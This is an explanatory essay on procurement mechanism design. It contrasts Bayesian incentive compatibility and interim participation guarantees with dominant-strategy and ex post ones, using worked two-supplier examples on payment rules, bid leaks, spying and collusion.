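# Robust mechanism design in procurement: Bayesian incentive compatibility in expectation versus ex post guarantees

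## Buying from suppliers who alone know their costs

Procurement is the purchase of goods, services or building works from outside suppliers. According to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*, government procurement came to 12.7% of GDP across OECD member countries in 2023, with health care taking the largest share. Private firms also procure when they order components or hire a contractor. In most of these purchases, the supplier knows more than the buyer about what the job will cost. For example, a road builder knows its wage bill and how many of its machines stand idle, but the agency that wants the road has to guess. The builder has little reason to reveal its costs, since a buyer who knew them would offer barely more than enough to cover them.

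Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for situations like this. Leonid Hurwicz started it, and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts that in 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In a sealed-bid tender, the messages are bids, and the rule determines the winner and the price. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is also a mechanism, with "yes" and "no" as the only messages.

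The buyer must commit to a payment rule before the supplier reports its costs. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) notes that an agency awarding infrastructure contracts, a firm buying components and a regulator setting utility prices must all commit to payment rules while knowing little about the supplier's technology or input costs. If the buyer could change the rule after reading the reports, a supplier that admitted to a low cost would get a low price, so suppliers would stop admitting to low costs.

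### What each side knows

Economists call a player's private information its type. Here a supplier's type is a single number, its cost of doing the job. The chapter *Classic Mechanism Design* divides the rules into a choice rule, which in procurement determines who gets the contract, and a payment rule, which determines how much each supplier receives. These definitions allow the buyer to pay suppliers that lose or to charge suppliers to enter.

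A supplier's payoff is the payment it receives, minus its cost if it does the work. A losing supplier's payoff is any payment it still receives, often zero, and a supplier that doesn't take part has a payoff of zero. Belloni, Lopomo and colleagues (2018), in *Budget-Constrained Procurement*, write the payoff as *m* − *cq* for a supplier that receives *m* and produces *q* units at a unit cost of *c*. With one indivisible contract, *q* is 1 or 0. The standard theory also assumes that suppliers are risk-neutral, so they value a 50% chance of receiving 100 the same as a certain 50. A small firm that one bad contract could bankrupt would value that chance at less than 50.

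A rival's cost may or may not be relevant to a supplier's own. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) draws this distinction for a seller facing several possible buyers. Bidders for a painting may differ only in how much they would enjoy looking at it, or they may have private information about whether it is an old master or a copy. In the second case, a bidder who learns that a rival values the painting at very little should reconsider what it is worth. Similarly, a rival's cost is irrelevant to a supplier's own if costs differ because one firm has cheaper labour, but highly relevant if they differ because one firm has drilled test holes and found rock under the site. Economists call the first case private values and the second interdependent values. Even with private values, Myerson notes, a supplier that learned a rival's cost might change its bid, though its own cost would stay the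 same.

The theory also assumes that types are drawn from a probability distribution, called the prior. Hartline (2016), a textbook manuscript on mechanism design, gives the usual version, the common prior, in which types are drawn at random from one distribution that everybody knows, and everybody knows that everybody knows it. Each player then works out its belief about the others from the prior and its own type. If costs are independent, a supplier learns nothing about its rivals' costs from its own, so it holds the same belief whatever its type. If costs move together, say because all suppliers buy the same steel, a supplier with a high cost should expect its rivals to have high costs as well.

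Assuming that the buyer has a prior over suppliers' costs is a strong assumption. Bergemann and colleagues write that buyers are likely to lack a reliable prior for novel products, for purchasing that runs from local to federal level, and where technologies or input markets change fast. For now, we assume the buyer has one.

### One contract, two suppliers

A buyer has one contract to award and two possible suppliers, A and B. Each supplier's cost is between 0 and 1, in millions of euros, with every value equally likely, and the two costs are independent. The buyer wants the job done even if it costs 1, and wants the cheaper supplier to do it.

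If the buyer could see both costs, it would hire the cheaper firm and pay that firm's cost, which on average is 1/3. Since it cannot, it might ask each supplier to report a cost, hire the one with the lower report, and pay what that supplier reported. If A's true cost is 0.7 and A reports 0.7, it makes nothing whether it wins or loses. If A reports 0.8 and B is honest, A wins whenever B's cost is above 0.8, which happens one time in five, and makes 0.1 when it does. That is 0.02 on average, so A exaggerates. Besides costing the buyer money, the exaggeration can send the job to the wrong firm. If B's cost is 0.75, B now wins although A would have done the work for less.

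A buyer could use many other schemes, such as several rounds of bidding, entry fees or a price that falls over time. There are too many to compare one by one, but the revelation principle makes it possible to search for the best. Several economists, including Myerson, found the principle independently in the late 1970s, building on earlier work by Allan Gibbard and Robert Aumann.

The argument applies to any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, meaning a plan for each supplier such that no supplier gains by changing its own plan alone. For example, in the equilibrium of an ordinary tender, where the lowest bid wins and the winner receives its bid, a supplier with a cost of 0.7 bids 0.85 and one with a cost of 0.6 bids 0.8. (This is the procurement version of a case that Hartline works out for a selling auction, where each of two buyers bids half its value.) The buyer could instead ask each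 supplier for its cost and enter the equilibrium bid on the supplier's behalf. A supplier that truthfully reports 0.7 has 0.85 entered for it, as before. If it reports 0.6 instead, the buyer enters 0.8. But the supplier could have bid 0.8 in the original tender and would not have gained by it, so it does not gain by lying about its cost either. In Myerson's phrase, a bidder who gained from the lie could already have gained by "lying to himself".

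In a direct mechanism, suppliers simply report their types. By the revelation principle, a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium can reach any outcome that a tender, auction or negotiation can reach in equilibrium, so the buyer can consider only mechanisms of this kind. The buyer doesn't have to run procurement this way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions, and that once researchers have found the best one, they can translate it back into something more realistic.

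The honest equilibrium may not be the only one, and suppliers may settle on another that is worse for the buyer. Maskin studied this problem in his work on implementation.

The principle also has a weaker and a stronger version. If the suppliers' original plans were best only on average, given how rivals' costs vary, then honesty in the direct mechanism is best on average. If the plans were best whatever rivals did, honesty is best whatever rivals report. Gibbard's original version was the stronger one.

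### Three moments

"On average" is incomplete until we specify what is averaged over, which depends on how much the supplier already knows. Hartline separates three stages.

*Ex ante*, A does not yet know its own cost, perhaps because its engineers have not looked at the drawings. It knows only the prior, and by symmetry it has an even chance of being the cheaper firm.

At the *interim* stage, A knows that its own cost is 0.7 but does not know B's. A wins if B's cost is above 0.7, which has probability 0.3 under the prior. Firms make most tendering decisions at this stage, since they usually price a job before deciding whether to bid. If B's cost really came from the range 0 to 0.8, A's chance of winning would be one in eight, and A would overestimate it by trusting the original prior.

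*Ex post*, both costs are known. B's turns out to be 0.9, and A is certain to get the job. In practice A may never learn B's cost, but one can still ask whether, if it did, it would regret having told the truth or taken part.

What counts as a good outcome also depends on when one measures people's welfare. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in this timing and in whether they account for people's incentives to lie. They give an example of a rule that is efficient when one accounts for those incentives, but that everyone involved might still vote to reject.

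A buyer writing the rules has to decide at which of these moments honesty and participation must be in a supplier's interest. Hurwicz's 1972 notion of incentive compatibility required truth-telling to be each participant's best choice whatever the others did. Hurwicz showed that in a standard exchange economy, no such mechanism can reach fully efficient outcomes if it must also leave nobody worse off for taking part. Partly because of findings like this, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, researchers moved to the Bayesian version, where honesty has to be the best choice only in expectation. That condition is easier to meet, so the designer has more mechanisms to choose from.

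### Honesty, participation and the buyer's own books

A guarantee that holds on average may not hold in every case. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), illustrates this with a seller and a buyer who negotiate over an object through a mediator. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. The two values are independent, and each possibility has probability one half. Both parties report their values to the mediator in confidence. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer reports $100, they trade at $50. If the reports are $0 and $20, they trade at $20 with probability 5/6. If the reports are $80 and $100, they trade at $80 with probability 5/6. If the reports are $80 and $20, they don't trade.

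A seller whose true cost is $0 then expects the following profit, if the buyer is honest:

| Seller's report | Buyer's value is $20 | Buyer's value is $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (the truth) | $16.67 | $50 | $33.33 |
| $80 (a lie) | $0 | $66.67 | $33.33 |

On average, lying gains the seller nothing, so honesty is only just an equilibrium. But if the seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported $100, honesty earns the seller $50 and lying earns it $66.67. The mediator's plan therefore works only if neither side learns the other's report before making its own. Leaked bids create the same problem for a buyer running a tender.

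A supplier's willingness to take part is separate from its honesty, and it too can hold on average or in every case. With a cost of 0.7 and a 0.3 chance of doing the work, A has an expected cost of 0.21, so it expects no loss as long as its average payment is at least 0.21. A buyer could meet that condition by paying A a flat 0.21 whether or not it wins, but A would then lose 0.49 every time it won, including when B's cost is 0.9. To rule out that loss, the buyer has to pay A at least 0.7 when it wins.

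A mechanism can also be incentive compatible but fail the participation condition. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism for funding public goods, such as bridges, in which people do best on average by being honest and the outcome is fully efficient. Some people, once they know their own type, would still rather stay out, so the mechanism works only where participation is compulsory.

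A buyer may be content to spend a certain sum on average across many contracts, or it may have a ceiling that no single purchase can exceed. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had a ceiling of $300 million when it ran an auction in September 2012 to subsidise mobile coverage in unserved areas. As Belloni and colleagues describe it, the commission ranked the bids by dollars per road-mile and paid bidders until the money ran out.

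A single problem can require some conditions to hold on average and others in every case. In *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, Börgers and Norman (2005) let people decide whether to take part when they know only their own type. They show that, with independent types, it does not matter whether payments have to balance on average or in every case. The model of Belloni and colleagues is closer to ordinary procurement. The buyer maximises its expected surplus under a budget that it may not exceed for any combination of supplier costs. They solve the problem with honesty and participation required at the interim stage, and again, for two suppliers, with both required ex post. The two versions give the buyer the same surplus when the budget is large enough to buy everything the buyer wants even from the most expensive supplier, but not for budgets in a middle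 range.

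## Guarantees that hold on average over the rivals' costs

If the buyer requires honesty and participation only at the interim stage, most details of a mechanism don't matter to the suppliers. A supplier deciding what to report doesn't know its rivals' costs, so it cares only about how likely each report is to win and how much it pays on average. Let Q(r) be the interim winning probability, the chance of winning with a reported cost of r, and let T(r) be the interim payment, the average payment for that report. Both are averages over the rivals' costs, assuming that the rivals report honestly. In the example with two suppliers, a report of r wins whenever the rival's cost is above r, so Q(r) = 1 − r.

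A supplier with a true cost of c that reports r expects a profit of T(r) − c·Q(r). The c stays put whatever the report, since a lie changes the price and the chance of getting the job but not the wage bill. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if, for every cost c and every report r,

T(c) − c·Q(c) ≥ T(r) − c·Q(r)

It is interim individually rational (interim IR) if, for every cost c,

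T(c) − c·Q(c) ≥ 0

The zero is the payoff from staying out. Myerson stated both conditions for a seller facing buyers. Narahari (2012), in *Myerson Optimal Auction*, adapts the problem to a buyer who minimises the average payment subject to the same two conditions. These formulas assume independent costs. If costs were correlated, Q and T would depend on the true cost as well as on the report.

### What a supplier's private knowledge earns it

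An honest supplier with cost c expects a profit of U(c) = T(c) − c·Q(c). A firm with cost 0.7 can report 0.8 and make the same profit as a firm with cost 0.8, plus 0.1 each time it does the work, so U(0.7) must be at least U(0.8) + 0.1·Q(0.8). A firm with cost 0.8 can report 0.7 and make the same profit as a firm with cost 0.7, minus 0.1 each time it does the work, so U(0.8) must be at least U(0.7) − 0.1·Q(0.7). The difference between the two profits is therefore between 0.1·Q(0.8) and 0.1·Q(0.7), which in the example is between 0.02 and 0.03.

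Such a gap can exist only if Q(0.7) is at least as large as Q(0.8). The same argument applies to any pair of costs, so reporting a higher cost must never raise the chance of winning, which is the monotonicity condition.

If the two costs are very close, the lower and upper bounds nearly meet, and profit falls at the rate Q(c) as cost rises. Adding up these small steps from c to the highest possible cost, here 1, gives the payment identity:

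U(c) = U(1) + ∫ Q(s) ds, with s running from c to 1

A type's expected profit is therefore the profit of the most expensive type plus the area under Q above its own cost. A buyer who wants to spend as little as possible sets U(1) to zero. With Q(s) = 1 − s, the area is (1 − c)²/2, so a supplier with a cost of 0.7 expects an information rent of 0.045 and one with a cost of 0 expects 0.5. Myerson also proved the converse for a selling auction, that honesty is optimal on average if Q is monotone and the payments satisfy the identity.

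The converse makes BIC easy to check. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) study a buyer of data whose suppliers have private costs per sample. Their formula for the ideal order can give fractions of a sample, so they round down. Rounding never gives a higher-cost supplier a larger order than a lower-cost one, so the mechanism is still BIC with payments that satisfy the identity.

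The buyer's choice of Q and U(1) determines the average payment. Myerson's version of this result, for sellers, is the revenue-equivalence theorem. Averaging the identity over c shows that a supplier's expected payment equals the average of Q(c) times its "virtual cost", c + F(c)/f(c), where F(c) is the prior probability of a cost of c or less and f(c) is the density at c. *Reduced Forms* (2026) points out that, for selling auctions, Myerson's problem is tractable because expected revenue is linear in interim probabilities such as Q(c).

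In the example, a firm with cost c has virtual cost 2c, so the buyer's expected payment is twice the expected cost of the firm that does the job. The cheaper firm's cost averages 1/3, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. No BIC and interim IR mechanism that always gets the job done has a lower expected payment.

### A pay-as-bid rule and a flat fee

The payment identity fixes the average payment for each report at T(c) = (1 − c²)/2, but it doesn't determine how the buyer divides that payment between the cases in which the supplier wins and those in which it loses. Two rules with the same averages can therefore treat a supplier very differently.

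Under the pay-as-bid rule, the buyer pays the winner (1 + r)/2, where r is its report, and pays the loser nothing. This is the truthful form of the ordinary tender in which a supplier with a cost of 0.7 bids 0.85. (Paying the winner the loser's report, as in a second-price auction, produces the same averages again.)

Under the flat-fee rule, the buyer pays every supplier (1 − r²)/2, win or lose, and the firm with the lower report has to do the job for no further money. It works a bit like a retainer. A supplier whose true cost is 0.7 faces these choices:

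| Report | Chance of winning | Pay-as-bid: price if it wins | Pay-as-bid: expected profit | Flat fee | Flat fee: expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.040 | 0.180 | 0.040 |

Under both rules, a supplier maximizes its expected profit by reporting its true cost, and a given misreport reduces that profit by the same amount. A supplier with cost c expects a profit of (1 − c)²/2 under either rule, and the buyer pays 2/3 on average.

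After the award, the two rules leave suppliers with very different profits. Under pay-as-bid, the supplier with a cost of 0.7 makes 0.15 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Under the flat fee, it makes 0.255 if it isn't chosen and loses 0.445 if it is. Any supplier with a cost above about 0.41 loses money by winning. This happens whenever both firms' costs exceed that level, or in about 34% of purchases. BIC and interim IR don't address whether a firm in that position would finish the work.

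The pay-as-bid rule has no such cases, because the payment (1 + c)/2 is never below the cost c. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) calls a mechanism "ex-post safe" if a bidder has a worthwhile way of bidding that it can never regret, and gives the ordinary tender as an example. So the pay-as-bid rule meets the ex post standard for participation, though it guarantees honesty only on average.

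The flat fee is attractive because the payment depends only on the supplier's own report, which helps when a player can't spend beyond a limit. In *Budget-Constrained Auctions with Heterogeneous Items*, Bhattacharya, Goel and colleagues (2012) use the selling counterpart, an all-pay mechanism, for bidders with fixed budgets, and prove that it earns at least a quarter of the revenue of the best BIC mechanism. They also concede that the all-pay mechanism is unrealistic in several situations, since it holds bidders to the deal even when they end up worse off.

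### Averages over other things

BIC and interim IR average over the other suppliers' types. The phrase "in expectation" can also refer to averages over other things.

A guarantee can also average over the supplier's own cost. Before it knows its cost, each firm in the example expects a profit of 1/6, the average of (1 − c)²/2. If the buyer could sign up both firms at that point, it could charge each of them 1/6 to enter and then run the pay-as-bid rule. Its net payment would average 1/3, the same as if it could see both costs and pay only the lower one. The arrangement is individually rational ex ante but not interim, because a firm that later finds its cost is above about 0.42 expects to lose money overall. Buyers can seldom use this arrangement, since few firms commit that early.

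The honesty condition is the same whether it is imposed before or after a firm learns its cost. Roberson (2026) explains in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* that if some group of types could gain by lying, a player could plan in advance to lie in exactly those cases, which would also raise its average payoff before it learns its type. Timing does matter for participation, because a firm that signs up before learning its cost does so for all its possible costs at once.

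That equivalence does not hold for approximate BIC, usually written ε-BIC. *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* (2010) requires that no type can gain more than ε on average by lying. Roberson instead bounds the gain on average across types, so a rare type can still gain a lot. With a tolerance of €1,000, a type that occurs one time in a hundred could gain €100,000 from a lie. Because "approximately incentive compatible" can refer to either definition, readers should check which one a paper uses.

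A guarantee can also hold only on average over the mechanism's own random draws. Suppose the buyer faces a single supplier. It could ask for a report r, buy with probability 1 − r by a random draw, and pay (1 − r²)/2 whatever the draw. Honesty is then best on average over the draw, which Bhattacharya and colleagues call "truthful in expectation", but a supplier that could see the draw first would often lie. The buyer could instead draw a price at random between 0 and 1 and make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the supplier accepts if the price is above its cost. The chance of a purchase and the average payment are the same as before, but honesty is now best for every possible draw, which Bhattacharya and colleagues call "universally truthful". They combine this distinction with the one between BIC and DSIC (honesty is best whatever the rivals report) to get four notions of honesty.

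*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) uses "in expectation" only for randomness in the environment, such as how a process unfolds over time, and its guarantees hold for every combination of types.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

Bei, Gravin and colleagues note in *Correlation-Robust Analysis of Single Item Auction* that in Bayesian models, economists more often assume Bayesian incentive compatibility with interim individual rationality, while computer scientists usually assume dominant-strategy incentive compatibility with ex post individual rationality. Under the computer scientists' assumptions, an honest player never takes a loss.

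In much of computer science, then, "Bayesian" refers only to the buyer's objective. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) is an example from procurement. In what the paper calls the Bayesian setting, the buyer has a budget and a known prior over sellers' costs, and uses the prior to maximise expected value minus payments. Honesty and participation, however, must hold for every combination of costs, and neither definition involves probabilities.

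Some papers in the field don't follow this convention. *Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation* (2024) uses BIC for the same kind of problem, a buyer with a fixed budget, and *Bayesian Incentive Compatibility via Fractional Assignments* combines BIC with a no-loss condition that holds in every case.

If honesty is best for each possible set of rivals' costs, it is also best on average over them, and the same holds for not losing money. Every mechanism that meets the ex post conditions therefore meets the average ones, but the reverse fails, as the flat-fee rule shows. The buyer in the economists' model chooses from a larger set of mechanisms, so it never does worse. This makes the best BIC mechanism a useful benchmark for stricter ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues use it this way for a seller whose buyers have budgets. Their mechanism offers items at preset prices to one buyer after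 another. This mechanism is universally truthful and DSIC, and they show that under a condition on the prior it earns a constant fraction of the best BIC revenue.

### What BIC takes for granted

The buyer and the suppliers must use the same prior to compute Q and T. Suppose supplier A, with a cost of 0.7, now believes that B's cost lies between 0 and 0.8, while the buyer still uses the old prior. Under pay-as-bid, A expects about 0.019 from reporting honestly but 0.025 from reporting 0.6, so it understates its cost. Under the flat fee, A expects 0.168 from reporting honestly. If it reports 0.8, it collects 0.18 and expects never to do the work, so it overstates its cost. The same change in belief lowers A's report under one payment rule and raises it under the other, so the buyer can't apply a standard correction without knowing what the suppliers believe.

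Suppliers' behavior is hard to predict if they have no usable beliefs about their rivals' costs. Bei and colleagues give this as their reason for not using BIC when nobody knows how the players' types are correlated. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* likewise requires DSIC when bidders have no information about one another's costs.

Both payment rules also rely on risk neutrality, but they fail in different ways without it. Suppose a firm with a cost of 0.7 gives a loss of one euro the same weight as a gain of 1.5 euros. Under the flat fee, its expected gain is 0.7 × 0.255, or about 0.179, and its weighted expected loss is 1.5 × 0.3 × 0.445, or about 0.200, so it stays out. Under pay-as-bid it takes part because it can't lose money, but risk aversion can still distort reports. A firm with the same cost that needs four times the profit to be twice as satisfied does best by reporting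 0.6, which lowers its margin but raises its chance of winning.

BIC also assumes equilibrium play. Honesty is best for A if B is honest, but not necessarily otherwise. Under pay-as-bid, if A expects B to pad its report by 0.1, A's best reply is to report 0.75 rather than its true cost.

The other equilibria can be very wasteful. Palazzotto and Cristi (2026), in *At What Cost?*, study pay-as-bid tenders with no ceiling on bids, where suppliers' costs are fixed and known to everybody. They construct equilibria in which each supplier is indifferent between all bids above some floor, which can be arbitrarily high. As the floor rises, cost differences become trivial next to the bids, and each supplier's chance of winning approaches an equal share, whatever its cost. If the most expensive possible firm costs twice as much as the cheapest, the winner's cost can come arbitrarily close to double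 the minimum. With a ceiling at the highest possible cost, the winner's expected cost exceeds the lowest by at most 13.5%. The direct pay-as-bid rule has this ceiling built in, because (1 + r)/2 never exceeds 1, but a buyer who runs the ordinary tender has to announce one.

Finally, reports have to stay sealed, as in Myerson's negotiation example. Suppose A has a cost of 0.7 and learns that B has reported 0.9. Under pay-as-bid, A reports slightly below 0.9 and gets almost 0.95 instead of 0.85. Under the flat fee, A reports slightly above 0.9 and collects about 0.095 without doing the work, which goes to B at a cost 0.2 higher.

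Green and Laffont (1987), in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, asked which decision rules can be implemented when the players can see each other's messages and revise their own. They had in mind two firms that talk informally about a joint venture before signing anything. With two parties and two possible decisions, they found that very few rules can be implemented, and that the outcome can take essentially only two values, however finely the parties' information varies. Full honesty generally fails because it reveals too much, so the parties do better with a few coarse messages. A buyer who can't keep bids sealed can instead require that honesty still be optimal after a leak. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) uses ex post incentive compatibility for this reason.

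## Guarantees that hold for every profile of costs

If a supplier learns a rival's cost report, it will still report its own cost honestly only if honesty is the best reply to that report. The buyer can't know in advance which report will leak, so it has to make honesty the best reply to every possible report. The conditions for honesty and participation must therefore hold for every profile of costs, not just on average.

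Let q(r, b) be A's chance of winning when A reports r and its rivals report b, and let m(r, b) be A's payment. (The interim quantities Q and T are the averages of q and m over b.) A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if, for every cost c, every report r and every b,

m(c, b) − c·q(c, b) ≥ m(r, b) − c·q(r, b)

The formula contains no probabilities over the rivals' costs, and it doesn't matter whether the rivals are honest. Ex post incentive compatibility (ex post IC) is the same inequality with b restricted to the rivals' true costs. It promises A that honesty is best whatever the rivals' costs are, provided the rivals report them truthfully. A mechanism is ex post individually rational (ex post IR) if, for every c and every b,

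m(c, b) − c·q(c, b) ≥ 0

so that an honest supplier never loses money. Pay-as-bid meets this last condition and the flat fee doesn't.

With private values, DSIC and ex post IC are equivalent. If B reports 0.9, A faces the same choice whether B's cost is 0.9 or 0.6, because B's cost affects A's profit only through B's report. Any report B could make is also a cost B could have, so if honesty is optimal for A whenever B is honest, it is also optimal when B lies.

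### The threshold payment

DSIC leaves the buyer very little freedom over prices. Suppose the buyer hires the firm with the lower report, and firm B has reported 0.9. Every winning report must bring firm A the same payment, since otherwise A would choose whichever winning report paid most. The same goes for losing reports. The payment for winning must also exceed the payment for losing by exactly 0.9. If the difference were 0.95, A would report 0.89 to get the job when its cost was 0.92. If it were 0.85, A would report 0.91 to avoid the job when its cost was 0.87.

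Ex post IR rules out charging losers, and a buyer who wants to spend little won't pay them. The winner then receives the threshold payment, the highest cost at which it would still have won. This holds for any award rule under which a supplier never loses the job by reporting a lower cost. Suppose B's cost is 0.9. If the buyer hires A only when A undercuts B by at least 0.1, A's threshold is 0.8. If the buyer instead has a price ceiling of 0.85, the threshold is 0.85.

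When the lowest report wins outright, the threshold is the second-lowest report, and the mechanism is the second-price auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom explain that this auction is appealing in the selling case because the winner cannot affect its own price, so a bid determines only whether the bidder wins.

Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays the higher of the two costs, which averages 2/3. The average payment is the same under pay-as-bid and the flat fee, but payments for individual purchases can differ widely. If the costs are 0.1 and 0.2, the buyer pays 0.2 under the second-price rule and 0.55 under pay-as-bid. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, it pays 0.9 under the second-price rule and still 0.55 under pay-as-bid.

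### When one firm's estimate bears on another's cost

DSIC and ex post IC differ when costs are interdependent. Suppose A and B have each surveyed a different half of a building site. A's cost is its own estimate plus half of B's, and B's cost is its own estimate plus half of A's. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) analyses an auction for buyers of an object, which this example adapts. If A's estimate is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, the job would cost A 0.95 and B 1.15. The buyer hires the firm with the lower estimate, which is A. A could have won with an estimate of up to 0.9, so the buyer pays A what the job would have cost it at that estimate, which is 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. A's profit is 0.4.

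If both firms are honest, A's profit from winning is always B's estimate minus its own, so A wants the job exactly when its estimate is the lower one. Honesty is therefore ex post IC. If B instead reports 0.6 when its estimate is 0.9, the buyer calculates A's payment from the false figure and pays 0.9, but the job still costs A 0.95. Honest A loses 0.05, and would have done better to report 0.65 and let B win. B loses the job with either report, so lying does not reduce its profit.

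Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, note that in general no efficient mechanism gives bidders a dominant strategy in this setting. They add that the usual mechanism has many other ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient. A supplier therefore has to trust its rivals to report honestly, but it doesn't have to assume they have particular costs.

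Sometimes firms need not trust their rivals to report honestly, because it is enough that everyone is rational. Bergemann and Morris let each firm rule out reports that no sensible rival would make, then the reports that make no sense given that, and so on. In a slightly modified auction, only honest reports survive this process if the weight on each rival's estimate is below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms. That limit is 1 with two firms and one half with three. With two firms and a weight above 1, a buyer who wants the cheaper firm cannot achieve even ex post IC. The firm with the higher estimate is then the cheaper one, so the buyer would have to reward firms for reporting high costs.

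A supplier may also know several separate things, such as what lies under the site and how full its order book is. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, cite a 2006 result by Philippe Jehiel and colleagues that, in nearly all cases, only trivial award rules can be ex post IC when values are interdependent and suppliers have information of this kind. Bergemann and Morris point to exceptions, for example where the problem is symmetric, but a buyer of complex works can't count on its problem being one of them.

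### The three payment rules under the same shocks

This example returns to private costs. Supplier A has a cost of 0.7, and only its beliefs about B vary. The table gives A's best choice and expected profit under each rule, and also the expected profit from honesty where honesty isn't best.

| What A believes about B's cost | Pay-as-bid | Flat fee | Second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 (correct) | Report 0.7: 0.045 | Report 0.7: 0.045 | Report 0.7: 0.045 |
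| Exactly 0.9 (leaked) | Just under 0.9: 0.25 (honesty 0.15) | Just over 0.9: 0.095 (honesty −0.445) | Report 0.7: 0.20 |
| Uniform on 0.5 to 1 | Report 0.7: 0.09 | Stay out: 0 (honesty −0.165) | Report 0.7: 0.09 |
| Uniform on 0 to 0.9 | Report 0.65: 0.035 (honesty 0.033) | Report about 0.78: 0.102 (honesty 0.099) | Report 0.7: 0.022 |

In the third row, A thinks B is weaker than it is. Under the flat fee, A then expects to do the work 60% of the time for a fee of 0.255, which doesn't cover its expected cost of 0.42. No other report earns a profit either, so A stays out, and B gets the job even if B's cost is 0.95. Pay-as-bid happens to be unaffected by this mistake. Ruling out B's costs below 0.5 doubles A's chance of winning with every report above 0.5, so A's best report doesn't change.

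In the fourth row, however, A shades its report to 0.65, and if B's cost is 0.68 the job goes to the more expensive firm. A expects to gain only about €1,400 on a job worth around €1 million, and many firms wouldn't misreport for that.

Under the second-price rule, A's best report is 0.7 in every row, and A will make that report if it recognises this. A's beliefs still affect how much it expects to earn, and so whether it bids at all. If preparing a tender cost €30,000, A would bid under the correct belief and stay out under the one in the fourth row. DSIC makes A's best report independent of its beliefs, and ex post IR guarantees that A won't lose money on the contract itself, but neither guarantees that A will recover the cost of preparing the tender.

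### The value of spying

The leak in the table was accidental, but a supplier can also seek out a rival's report, and the payment rule determines how much that report is worth. Suppose A could always see B's honest report before making its own. Under the second-price rule, this information would be worth nothing to A. Under pay-as-bid, A would undercut B whenever B reported more than 0.4, because the buyer would then pay A more than its cost of 0.7. A's expected profit would rise from 0.045 to 0.09, so the information would be worth €45,000. Under the flat fee, A would always report slightly more than B and collect the fee without working. Its expected profit would rise from 0.045 to 1/3, so the information would be worth about €288,000.

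McLean and Postlewaite note that if a mechanism isn't ex post incentive compatible, players have a reason to learn one another's types, and their beliefs when they report then depend on what they learned. The buyer can no longer take the prior as given, as the Bayesian approach requires. If the mechanism is ex post incentive compatible, the buyer can ignore spying. Approximate ex post incentive compatibility may be enough. If honest reporting is optimal ex post with probability at least 1 − ε, the gain from spying is at most ε times the largest possible gain, so a modest cost of spying will deter it.

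Suppliers sometimes spy on their rivals' bids. In 2019 the utility Dominion Energy invited closed bids for a power plant in Virginia projected to cost more than $500 million. An insider passed the bids of General Electric and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to Siemens Energy, which found that its own bid was weaker than General Electric's by some metrics. Siemens Energy then submitted a lower bid and won. It pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay $104 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Siemens Energy, Inc. pleads guilty to stealing confidential competitor information*.

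A leak need not raise the price. In the running example, if B reports 0.5, the buyer pays 0.75 whether or not A undercuts B, so the buyer's accounts look normal. But if A does undercut B, the work costs 0.7 instead of 0.5.

Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), in *Stealed-bid Auctions*, looked for bid leaks in Russian requests for quotations, which are small pay-as-bid tenders. A favoured firm that knows the other bids would be expected to bid last, close to the deadline, and win narrowly. Using data from 2014 to 2018, they trained a classifier to tell winners from runners-up by these signs. Some honest firms also bid late because they fear leaks. To account for this, Ivanov and Nesterov removed each true winner, treated the runner-up as the winner, and measured how well the classifier did on these artificial tenders. They estimate that leaks affected about 9% of tenders and raised prices by 1.5%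 overall. Both estimates assume that the artificial tenders resemble tenders without leaks.

### What the ex post conditions leave out

DSIC compares one supplier's honest report with its own possible lies, taking everyone else's reports as given, so it doesn't rule out deals between suppliers. If A's cost is 0.7 and B's is 0.9, A can bribe B to report 1 and be paid 1 instead of 0.9. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, explains why B would keep to such a deal. A still reports 0.7, so B can't take the job without losing money, and if B breaks its promise, A sees the lower price and withholds the bribe. Under pay-as-bid, A has to report a high cost to profit from the deal, and B can then undercut it. *The vulnerability of auctions to bidder collusion* (2009) shows that details such as how bidders register and what the auctioneer reveals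 during the bidding can also block some kinds of collusion in second-price auctions or make them easier.

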